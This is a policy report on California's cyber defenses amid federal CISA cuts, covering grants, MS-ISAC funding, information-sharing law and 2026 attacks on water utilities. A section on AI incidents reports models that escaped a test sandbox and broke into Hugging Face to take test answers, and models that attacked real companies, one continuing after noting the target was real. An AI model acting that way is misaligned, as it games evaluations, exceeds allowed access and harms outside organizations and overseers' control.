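The duplication argument is stronger for some programs than for others. Chemical inspectors no longer have the authority to inspect, so it makes little sense to keep paying them, and states can run many school safety programs themselves. CISA and Cal-CSIC also overlap somewhat in cybersecurity, since both help organizations find weaknesses in their networks. But many state and local leaders and cybersecurity experts told Cybersecurity Dive that only the federal government has the resources and expertise to protect infrastructure effectively. California is one of the richest states, yet its own center was short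 of staff and had no water equipment in its laboratory.

The core mission argument best fits CISA's work for the federal government. The request includes $1.4 billion for cybersecurity and would increase funding for the program that monitors federal networks. But infrastructure operators would get fewer tests, fewer advisers and less training, even though the administration also considers protecting them part of the core mission.

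John Bambenek, who runs a cybersecurity consulting firm, went further in SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026). He argued that the White House wanted CISA to protect only the federal government's computers and leave states, local governments and industry "to fend for themselves". He was right that CISA would do less for these groups, but he overstated the case, because it would still test some networks and would add state coordinators.

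Other critics emphasized that CISA passes on what the government knows about attackers. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security company BreachLock, called the agency a lifeline between government intelligence and the private companies that run infrastructure. States and private firms would find that role hard to replace because they lack the same access to intelligence about foreign hackers. Sehgal's company sells cyber defense services, but his commercial interest doesn't obviously explain his view, since he might well gain customers if CISA offered less free help.

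Aaron Colclough of Suzu Labs was less alarmed. He complained in AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* that the first budget document did not match dollars to specific programs, but he described the request as a typically high opening bid before Congress settled the real numbers.

The department later published more detail, but its summary still lists $600 million, or 85 percent of the listed decreases, under "Efficiencies and Optimization". This heading covers vacant jobs and cheaper contracts as well as the closure of whole offices. Cutting a vacant job does not take anyone away from a utility that CISA is helping today, but losing a field adviser might. Without a breakdown of the $600 million, it is hard to tell how much CISA could save without reducing its services. The 60 percent reduction in testing shows that efficiency does not account for all of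 it.

### What Congress did with the request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 Homeland Security bill 34 to 27 on June 11, 2026. The bill includes $2.4 billion for CISA. It would also redirect $100 million from earlier appropriations to support CISA's core functions, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026).

Democrats called the bill a $250 million cut, CyberScoop reported in *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. That matches the difference between the 2026 law and a budget of roughly $2.4 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027*, lists $694 million for cyber operations such as managing vulnerabilities and hunting for intruders. A year earlier, the House subcommittee had approved $758 million under a similar description. The new bill also includes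 $31 million to fill critical positions.

The House committee would give CISA slightly less in total than Trump requested, but its summary mentions no weapons work under CISA. If the bill leaves that work elsewhere, as the 2026 law did, CISA's existing programs would get nearly $200 million more than under Trump's plan. In that case, House Republicans would be accepting a little over half of the cut he wanted from the 2026 level, about the same share as Congress accepted of the cut he requested for 2026.

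By late July, the full House had passed only three of its 12 spending bills, and the Homeland Security bill was not one of them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *House Republican 2027 Funding Bills Fall Far Short of What Is Needed* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee had not yet considered any. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of five bills, including the one for Homeland Security, and four days later it published the last of the 12. The November 12 announcement does not include an amount for CISA or a record of a vote, so the text was a starting point for negotiations with the House rather than a decision by the Senate.

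Meanwhile, CISA was operating under the stopgap that runs through December 11, presumably at the rate of its $2.605 billion budget for 2026.

As of December 6, 2026, Congress had not enacted any part of the $707 million cut proposed in the 2027 request. CISA had $268 million less than in 2025, but that reduction came from the 2026 law.

Rejecting the cut would not by itself bring back the employees who left CISA. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors more spending on social programs, criticized the House's 2027 bills for lacking safeguards against an administration that cuts staff even when Congress has funded them. CISA's experience supports that concern, since most of its staff losses occurred before Congress had cut its budget.

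## Federal services and grants for states and cities

When Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program, the California Governor's Office also noted two problems outside CISA's budget. Federal funding for MS-ISAC had ended, and the future of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program was uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the office did not mention, protects companies that share data about attacks. It now depends on extensions of a few months at a time. A small water utility receives warnings from MS-ISAC, can use the grants to pay for repairs, and benefits from the 2015 law because it encourages the companies that spot attacks first to tell others.

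### MS-ISAC

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs MS-ISAC. For about two decades the federal government paid for MS-ISAC's core services, so members got them free. MS-ISAC pools what its members see. If hackers use a malicious website to break into a school district in Ohio, MS-ISAC's analysts can add the site to a list, and a blocking tool then stops computers at every participating utility from connecting to it. A California utility with three employees would be unlikely to learn about the site any other way. Some members also have a sensor called Albert, which monitors their network traffic for signs of an intruder.

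Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reported that 18,000 organizations used the free service, including public hospitals, utilities, schools and police forces.

The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* describes how the federal government withdrew its money in two steps. On March 6, 2025, it canceled funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis, incident response and training. The center kept those services going by spending more than $1 million a month of its own money. Federal money for the sensors, the blocking tool and security advisories continued until September 30, 2025, when CISA's agreement with the center ended.

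CISA called this the agreement's "planned end" and part of a new model in which it would help state and local governments directly. It said the change would strengthen accountability, maximize impact and let those governments take the lead. CISA did not say in its announcement what was wrong with MS-ISAC or how much money the change would save. John Gilligan, the center's chief executive, told Help Net Security in *CISA says it will fill the gap* that the department and CISA had chosen not to renew the funding. He also called MS-ISAC the nation's most successful public-private partnership. He was defending his own organization, but CISA offered no evidence against that claim.

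CISA's direct help, which includes free vulnerability scans and phishing tests, covers part of the loss. But CISA offered "bi-monthly" calls about current threats, while MS-ISAC has analysts on duty day and night. CISA also told local governments to rely on its field advisers, whose numbers the 2027 budget request would reduce, and on the grant program, which expired the same month as the agreement.

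MS-ISAC has charged for membership since October 2025. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*, an organization with an annual operating budget under $25 million pays at most $1,495 a year. For a utility with 800 connections, that is less than $2 per connection annually, so the price alone should not keep many utilities out. But someone still has to persuade the utility's board to pay for a service whose value is hard to see in a year without an attack.

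Organizations that don't join still get some warnings, but later. The center usually posts its advisories publicly within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and it publishes its analysts' reports about two weeks after members receive them. A three-day delay is long if attackers now exploit new flaws within hours, as CDT warned in Cal-Secure 2.0.

A state can also buy one membership for all its public bodies. Texas did this for more than 6,000 eligible entities, Industry Insider reported. California followed in the spring of 2026, and CalChiefs shared the news on April 20 in *Announcing Free MS-ISAC Services for California Public Sector Entities!* (2026). For about six months before that, a California water district had to buy its own membership or go without. Cal OES said organizations that had already paid had until June 2 to claim a partial refund or a credit. Its announcements do not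 give the cost to the state.

The sponsorship restores most of what a small utility had before. Help after an attack comes only "as resources allow". Albert sensors, penetration tests and round-the-clock monitoring of a member's security logs cost extra, although the federal government used to pay for some of the sensors.

The governor's office wrote in August that the move to paid services was straining smaller jurisdictions. That may be true in states without a statewide membership, but California had by then been paying the basic fee for its own public bodies for almost four months. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had proposed restoring the federal money.

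### The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program

MS-ISAC can tell a utility that its pump controller is open to the internet, and a grant can pay for the fix. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it $1 billion for fiscal 2022 through 2025. CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) run it.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gives money to states, which must pass at least 80 percent of it to local governments. At least 25 percent of the whole award must go to rural areas, according to CISA's *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Fact Sheet*. The rural share helps a utility with 800 connections, which would otherwise have to compete with cities that employ grant writers.

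The program became less generous over time. CISA's *DHS Launches Over $100 Million in Funding to Strengthen Communities’ Cyber Defenses* (2025) announced $91.7 million for the program's last year, less than a tenth of the four-year total. The share of project costs that recipients had to pay also rose, from 30 percent in fiscal 2024 to 40 percent in fiscal 2025, according to the Wisconsin Division of Enterprise Technology's *Cybersecurity Grants*. Wisconsin's applicants did not have to pay the 2024 share, but the 2025 requirement remained. Gergen, a North Dakota official, told StateScoop that participation among local governments had been very good, but that the rising shares had made it untenable for many of them. A rule meant to make recipients commit to a project can therefore exclude the places that most need outside money.

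In California, Cal OES chooses who gets the grants. In 2024, it announced $22.6 million for 113 state, local and tribal governments, an average of $200,000 each. In early 2026, it offered almost $11.5 million more from the federal budget for fiscal 2024. According to its *California Is Taking Action to Strengthen Cybersecurity with Grant Program*, Cal OES set aside more than $9.6 million of this for cities, counties, school districts, special districts and tribes, and $1.8 million for state agencies. Special districts include many of the state's public water suppliers.

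Applicants had until March 13 to send Cal OES a notice of interest, a project worksheet and the results of a survey about their own security. If the awards again average $200,000, the local share will pay for about 48 projects. California has more than 2,800 community water systems, and the publicly owned ones had to compete with schools and city governments. A grant could make a large difference to one utility, but the program was far too small to secure most of the state's water systems.

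Public accounts of what the money bought are general. Cal OES says it helps agencies hire and train security staff and improve their digital defenses, and Gergen said North Dakota had used it to assess local governments' security. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reported that the 80 percent rule had prompted many states to extend their own security services to local governments. That is probably a better use of small sums than hundreds of separate purchases. But none of these accounts measures whether the recipients suffered fewer or less damaging attacks.

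FEMA ruled in June 2026 that recipients could use the grants to buy the Center for Internet Security's services individually, but not an MS-ISAC membership that bundled them, because FEMA could not judge whether the bundle's price was reasonable. The center explained the ruling in *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* and later announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants could also pay for membership. The change helps states that still have grant money but does not provide new funding.

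The program's authorization expired in September 2025, although the governor's office described the program in August 2026 as "nearing the end of its current funding phase". The effect has been slow to appear because grants take a long time to reach local governments. The federal government issued the fiscal 2025 awards in September 2025, according to Cal OES's *DHS/FEMA Grant Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), and Wisconsin was still accepting applications for 2024 money in October 2026. Once the states have distributed the 2025 awards, there will be no more grants from the program unless Congress acts.

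In 2025, the House advanced the PILLAR Act, a bipartisan bill that would fund the program through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Associations of states and cities asked the Senate in June 2026 for $300 million for one year, somewhat more than the program's average of $250 million. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress to renew the program, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

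The grants' chances of renewal improved on November 3, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, said Democrats would prioritize extending the grants and do more for water systems (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Democrats do not take over until January 2027, and in early December there was no sign that the outgoing Congress had renewed the program.

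### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The law addresses legal risks that can discourage companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Suppose a company that makes pump controllers discovers that hackers are breaking into them from a particular server. Other manufacturers and every utility with such a controller would want to know, but the company's lawyers may worry that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust law, that customers could sue, or that a report to the government could become public.

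The act removes much of that risk by shielding companies from antitrust and other liability when they share threat information in the way it allows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. It also exempts that information from federal and state disclosure rules. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. An automated federal exchange built for the act sends technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, directly to participants' security equipment. Most of these signs come from government agencies, some from classified operations.

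Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites CISA's guidance. Congress then extended the act to September 30, 2026, and as of December 6, the latest stopgap had extended it to December 11.

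The Trump administration still supports the cyber information-sharing act, and its cyber officials have asked Congress for a straightforward extension. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support a long extension only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to renew the act through fiscal 2035 without that condition. Paul's concern is legitimate, but it relates to past government contacts with social media companies, while the act covers technical data about attacks. Peters has accused him of confusing the act with the agency.

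Supporters of a long extension hope to attach it to the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported on November 2 that the House version would renew the act for ten years but the Senate version would not. If the attempt fails, Congress could again extend the act by a few months in the next stopgap bill.

The lapses seem to have done little damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act, companies may share less and part of the market for cybersecurity services may collapse. Daniel is closer to the daily exchange of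 data, but a permanent expiry could do more damage than he saw, because the longest lapse lasted six weeks and companies could expect Congress to renew the act.

The short extensions also leave the act's old definitions in place, a problem that affects water systems more directly. The definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology or AI, so a company may hesitate to report a flaw in a pump controller or a new way of attacking with an AI model. Experts consulted by the GAO for a November 2026 report said that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported. Daniel thought a generous reading of the existing text could cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to update it.

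### What California can replace

California can replace most of the services that are for sale, as its MS-ISAC membership shows, and it could also replace the grants. The $11.5 million offered in early 2026 is about half of what the 2023–24 state budget gave Cal OES for its share of Cal-CSIC, so replacing that amount would be a significant expense for the center but a small one for the state. A state grant program could also help poor districts by dropping the federal matching requirement, but the state would have to fund it every year.

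Information from outside California is harder to replace. Cal-CSIC has its own automated exchange, which sends its partners details of phishing emails and other signs of attack. The exchange can warn a utility in Fresno about an attack on one in San Diego. But if hackers start with utilities in Minnesota, Cal-CSIC will learn of those attacks only if someone outside California shares the information.

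MS-ISAC can fill that gap only if it has enough members in other states. The Center for Internet Security says that statewide memberships now cover 38 percent of the US population and nearly 28,000 eligible organizations, and that membership peaked at just over 19,000 when the service was free. Many eligible organizations may never enroll, so it is unclear whether MS-ISAC now receives information from more of the country or less. If utilities in other states drop out, California will get less for its money, and sponsoring more of its own utilities will not make up for the loss.

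States also cannot replace federal intelligence about foreign hackers. Daniel said that CISA had been sending fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to smaller budgets and fewer staff. The incident-reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 could provide more complete information about cyberattacks, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and the White House has been reviewing it since October 1, 2026.

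California also has limited power to replace the 2015 law. The Legislature can keep reports to Cal-CSIC confidential, as AB 979 does for information shared under its AI playbook. But it cannot exempt a company from federal antitrust law, so a manufacturer in another state would still need protection from Congress before warning its competitors about a flaw in their pump controllers.

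## AI hacking incidents and attacks on utilities, April to August 2026

Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program after two largely unrelated series of events. AI developers found that their most capable models could break into computer systems, and several models broke into real systems during tests. Meanwhile, hackers tampered with the controls of water utilities in at least 12 states. Three days before Newsom's directive, malware forced Suisun City, in Northern California, to shut down its computer network.

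In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, Newsom called attacks "faster, more sophisticated, and more frequent" and argued that California had to build defenses to match. The AI tests showed that attacks can be faster and more sophisticated, and the water attacks suggest they were becoming more frequent. But nobody has shown that the people who attacked the water utilities or Suisun City used AI.

### What AI models did in tests

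On April 7, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing in response to the hacking abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In controlled tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and exploited them without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing held on the day of Newsom's directive.

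Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies and infrastructure organizations early access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. A small water utility would benefit only indirectly, when its software vendors issued patches.

The tests measured what a model could do and did not track real attacks. They still gave defenders reason to worry, because experts had reviewed much of this software for years without finding the flaws, and anyone with a similar model could find them too.

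In June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models were months away from being able to carry out major cyberattacks that could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, June 23). An incident little more than two weeks later made this forecast more credible.

From July 9 to July 13, two OpenAI models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit vulnerabilities, and it had deliberately weakened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in its software, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

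OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models reached Hugging Face's production database and took test solutions from it. They also used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Hugging Face's own analysis, which the Assembly's paper quotes from Politico, found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but that no human could have worked so fast.

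Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it could not tell which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents had stopped the activity by the time OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI named its models as the source on July 21. It wrote that its security staff had also noticed something unusual, but did not say when.

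OpenAI then tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It deactivated the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype, and reported the flaw in the test environment to the software's maker. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defense and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

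OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps run the tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

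In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used stolen login details to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's internet-facing application.

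Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and later reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. But the public software registry's automatic security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It promised to monitor test records more closely, improve its tools for investigating them and apply stricter checks to the companies that run its tests. It also began arranging an outside review by METR.

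Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is mostly fair, because the models had false information about where they were and none deliberately tried to escape. But in all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7 stated in its reasoning that the system was real, and it never stopped because of it. The research model did stop when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic later tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates".

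On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal systems of a company Meta did not name.

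Irregular attributed the incident to the same setup error that Anthropic had disclosed, said no open issues remained, and promised a paper on how to run such tests safely. Meta said it was investigating. It is unclear who first noticed the intrusion. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, questioning whether the company could contain its models and detect unusual behavior as it happened.

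Google's Gemini models had also broken into protected systems, in three cases that Newsom could not have known about from public reports. Google knew about the cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked, so other developers and defenders learned of them two months later than they could have. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Google did not disclose them earlier because the models had done no harm and had stopped once they determined that the companies were real.

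California had its own channel for reporting such incidents, but developers may not have had to use it. According to the Assembly's paper, SB 53 requires them to tell Cal OES about safety incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the companies reported such harm. If that description is right, Cal-CSIC cannot rely on the law to find out when a model breaks into a company's computers but causes less harm than that.

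AI did the hacking in all these incidents, but no criminal or foreign government directed it. The developers had also removed some of the protections they put on their public products, and Anthropic said those protections would have blocked what its models did. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models could do than of what an attacker could have done with a public version that summer.

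### The attacks on water utilities

Water utilities faced human attackers. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the EPA, FBI, CISA and National Security Agency warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking operational technology at drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). Some of the attacks had already caused disruption. The United States and Iran had been at war since February 28. On July 22, CISA warned again that Iranian hackers were tampering with industrial controllers.

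Four days later, hackers began attacking community water systems across Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they hit more than 30 on July 26 and 27.

The worst disruption that Minnesota cities described was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. The attackers shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant, leaving only the water already in the tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours. Workers disconnected the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, Mayor Nate George said in *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

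In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack cut communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. Staff ran the equipment manually, and the water supply continued. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service after attacks on their automated controls, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

Most of the other systems on Minnesota's list may have had no service interruption. The state's technology agency counted a system as "impacted" if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not customers lost service, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. By July 30, no Minnesota community was asking residents to change how they used their drinking water.

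The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. On July 30, the FBI and EPA (2026) announced that water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. Michigan said on August 1 that attackers had hit nine of its systems and that all nine continued to operate safely. Paganini (2026) wrote in *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama* that reports from those two states had raised the total to at least 12 states by August 11, the day after Newsom's announcement.

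CISA also counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that hackers targeted in July. This was the first federal figure for this wave of attacks, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA did not publish a full list of the affected states, so it is unclear whether California was among them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, used public reports to compile its own count of 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). Minnesota may have suffered the most attacks, but its statewide response may also have found cases that other states missed.

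Accounts of the damage differ. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, but the FBI and EPA reported that tampering had caused flooding and a loss of water pressure at some systems. Alec Davison, an analyst at the water industry's WaterISAC, wrote that attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced utilities to operate manually for long periods. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), another Washington Post story, did not say which utilities he meant. These accounts can both be right, since losing a treatment plant for a few hours is a major event for a town like Braham even if it is minor nationally.

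An attack that operators cannot see would be more dangerous than the Braham incident, where staff noticed the problem because the plant had stopped. In its July 22 warning, CISA described tampering that could let equipment enter an unsafe condition without alerting anyone. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at the industrial security company Dragos, said operators would still see normal displays.

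### Who was responsible

Several officials told The Washington Post that US intelligence agencies judged Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion. The FBI would not say whom it suspected. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) notes that CISA did not name the attackers when it published its July count.

The public evidence against Iran is circumstantial. Federal agencies had been warning since the spring that Iranian hackers were attacking similar equipment. A group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard had claimed responsibility for the 2023 attack on a Pennsylvania water system. The war also gave Iran a motive.

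Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said she would be "shocked" if Iran were not responsible for the attacks. She told PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that investigators ask early on whether they have recently seen similar targeting. Joe Slowik, who directs threat research at Dataminr, specifically named the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. An expert who spoke to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* thought the attackers were opportunistic, but that the attacks were almost certainly a result of the war.

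Iran is the most likely culprit on this evidence. But another group could have copied the attacks, because they took little skill and CISA had publicly described the kind of equipment hackers were targeting.

President Trump rejected the suggestion that Iran was involved. At a cabinet meeting on July 31, he blamed the attack on Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" government and its "corrupt governor", Tim Walz, a Democrat. He said Iran had bigger problems than Minnesota. The Associated Press noted that he offered no evidence. Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible and that other states had been hit too.

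Trump's explanation doesn't fit the attacks in the six other states. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, wondered whether Trump believed that those states had also hacked themselves. Even if Minnesota had managed its water systems badly, that would explain only why an attack succeeded, not who carried it out.

A more reasonable argument concerns the state's role. George, Braham's mayor and a Republican candidate for state auditor, said responsibility for secure utilities fell mostly on states that order local governments to upgrade their systems without paying for the work. But Minnesota did not join Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa in going to court against EPA's 2023 attempt to have water systems' cybersecurity inspected.

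### Old weaknesses in the water systems

The attackers used simple methods, according to Davison. They got into controllers that utilities had connected to the internet, often with a weak password or none, and changed the passwords to lock out the operators. In the attacks CISA counted, the controllers were most often connected directly to a cellular modem. The FBI and EPA had seen attacks on only two series of controllers, both made by Rockwell Automation, but they warned owners of other equipment to take similar precautions.

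The small utility with 800 connections could easily have such a controller. Its three employees may not know it, because many small and medium-sized utilities pay contractors to set up their equipment, and some contractors leave the factory password in place. Joshua Corman, an infrastructure security expert at the Institute for Security and Technology, said the same vulnerabilities should, in theory, exist in all 50 states.

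Corman also argued that under half a percent of US water systems were paying attention to cybersecurity, since only about 420 of roughly 151,000 belong to WaterISAC. This estimate is too low, because only about a third of those systems serve residential communities year-round, and a utility can take security seriously without joining WaterISAC, for example by using MS-ISAC or state services. But the July attacks show that many utilities had not taken basic precautions.

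Gizmodo wrote in August that it was unclear whether the attackers used AI. They might have used it to find exposed controllers or write their tools, but they could have carried out the attacks without it.

### The Suisun City attack

Malware infected Suisun City's computer network at about 5:45 a.m. on Friday, August 7. It disrupted the routing of 911 calls, police and fire dispatch, and access to records, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026). The city shut down its whole network to contain the malware and preserve evidence. The shutdown also took the city's online services offline and closed City Hall.

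Emergency services kept working because Solano County took over dispatch. The city declared a state of emergency on August 8, according to CBS News' *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems* (2026). The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and Cal OES helped the city investigate.

Suisun City took much longer to recover than Braham. *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack* (Jones, 2026) reported on September 23 that the city had returned to regular operations more than a month after the attack. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Braham restored one plant's controls while Suisun City had to recover an entire city network.

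SC Media reported signs of ransomware, but the city had not confirmed the type of attack. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI or had a connection to Iran. *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (Coker, 2026) reported that two other local governments, Coweta in Oklahoma and Washburn County in Wisconsin, suffered cyber incidents at around the same time. Ransomware gangs were attacking local governments long before the current AI models existed, so the timing alone does not suggest AI was involved.

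*New California AI Cyber Defense Program* (Hernandez, 2026) described Newsom's directive as coming "on the heels" of the Suisun City attack. The attack may have made the announcement seem more urgent, but it probably did not inspire the program, because Cal-Secure 2.0 already contained several of the same ideas.

### The case for AI-based defense

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest support for Newsom's view. An attacker that takes thousands of actions over a weekend can do a lot of damage before a small security team returns on Monday. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped stop the intrusion, and its staff used AI models to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face is a technology company with AI specialists, so a county government may not get the same results from similar tools.

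Mythos Preview supports a different use of AI, finding unknown flaws before attackers do. Software makers can benefit most, because they can fix a flaw for all their customers at once. California could use such a model on software its own agencies write, as CDT proposed in July.

Anthropic's incidents are less clear evidence for AI-based defense. Its models got into real systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary network hardening might have stopped them. The two organizations that had not noticed the intrusions needed better detection, but it would not have to use AI.

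One of Anthropic's models also scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach its test target. A human attacker might never try a utility with 800 connections, but an AI model can check thousands of organizations with little effort. This makes it more urgent for small utilities to improve their security, even if they only need a better password.

The water attacks mainly support the case for ordinary precautions. On July 30, CISA advised utilities to disconnect their controllers from the internet as soon as possible and change default passwords. AI could help Cal-CSIC's existing scans find exposed controllers, but the utility or its contractor would still have to make these changes. Utilities had more than three months to act on the April warning before the Minnesota attack.

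The federal field advisers Trump proposed to cut might therefore have helped such utilities more than a new AI tool would. They could have shown a small staff how to take a controller offline and still be able to run the pumps. AI could make that advice cheaper to provide, but the attacks are not evidence that a lack of AI was the problem.

The attacks are better evidence that hacking was becoming more frequent. On July 30, CISA reported a "significant increase" in the targeting of water system controllers. The size of the increase is hard to judge, though, because there was no earlier federal count to compare with the July figure, and utilities may have looked more carefully for intruders after the Minnesota attack made the news.

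Newsom's argument is stronger if it is about future attacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who proposed federal legislation after the water attacks, said that "AI didn't create this threat, but it's accelerated it" (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The evidence from the water systems fits his claim that AI didn't create the threat. It is plausible that AI has accelerated it, given what the models did in tests, but there is no public evidence that AI accelerated these attacks. A state can still reasonably prepare for AI-assisted attacks before one shuts down a water plant, as long as the preparations do not delay simpler repairs.

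The Suisun City attack is weak evidence either way. The city had not said how the malware got in, so it is impossible to tell whether AI-based defenses would have stopped it. The long recovery does suggest that the city could have used more help with incident response, and Solano County's role in dispatch shows the value of having another agency ready to take over.

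## What the governor ordered on August 10, 2026

Newsom's office announced the AI Cyber Defense Program on a Monday morning, according to Industry Insider's *California Announces New Statewide AI Cyber Defense Program*. The announcement gives agencies their instructions in three bullet points, and no other text of the directive seems to be public. The rest consists of officials' statements, criticism of the Trump administration and a list of Newsom's earlier AI policies.

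The California Governor's Office first listed four goals: to establish the program, improve cybersecurity coordination across state government, expand AI-enabled defenses for local governments and infrastructure, and prepare for AI-related incidents. None of the three instructions deals separately with coordination or preparedness. The new AI cybersecurity officers may be meant to help with both, but the governor's office did not explain how.

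### The program inside Cal-CSIC

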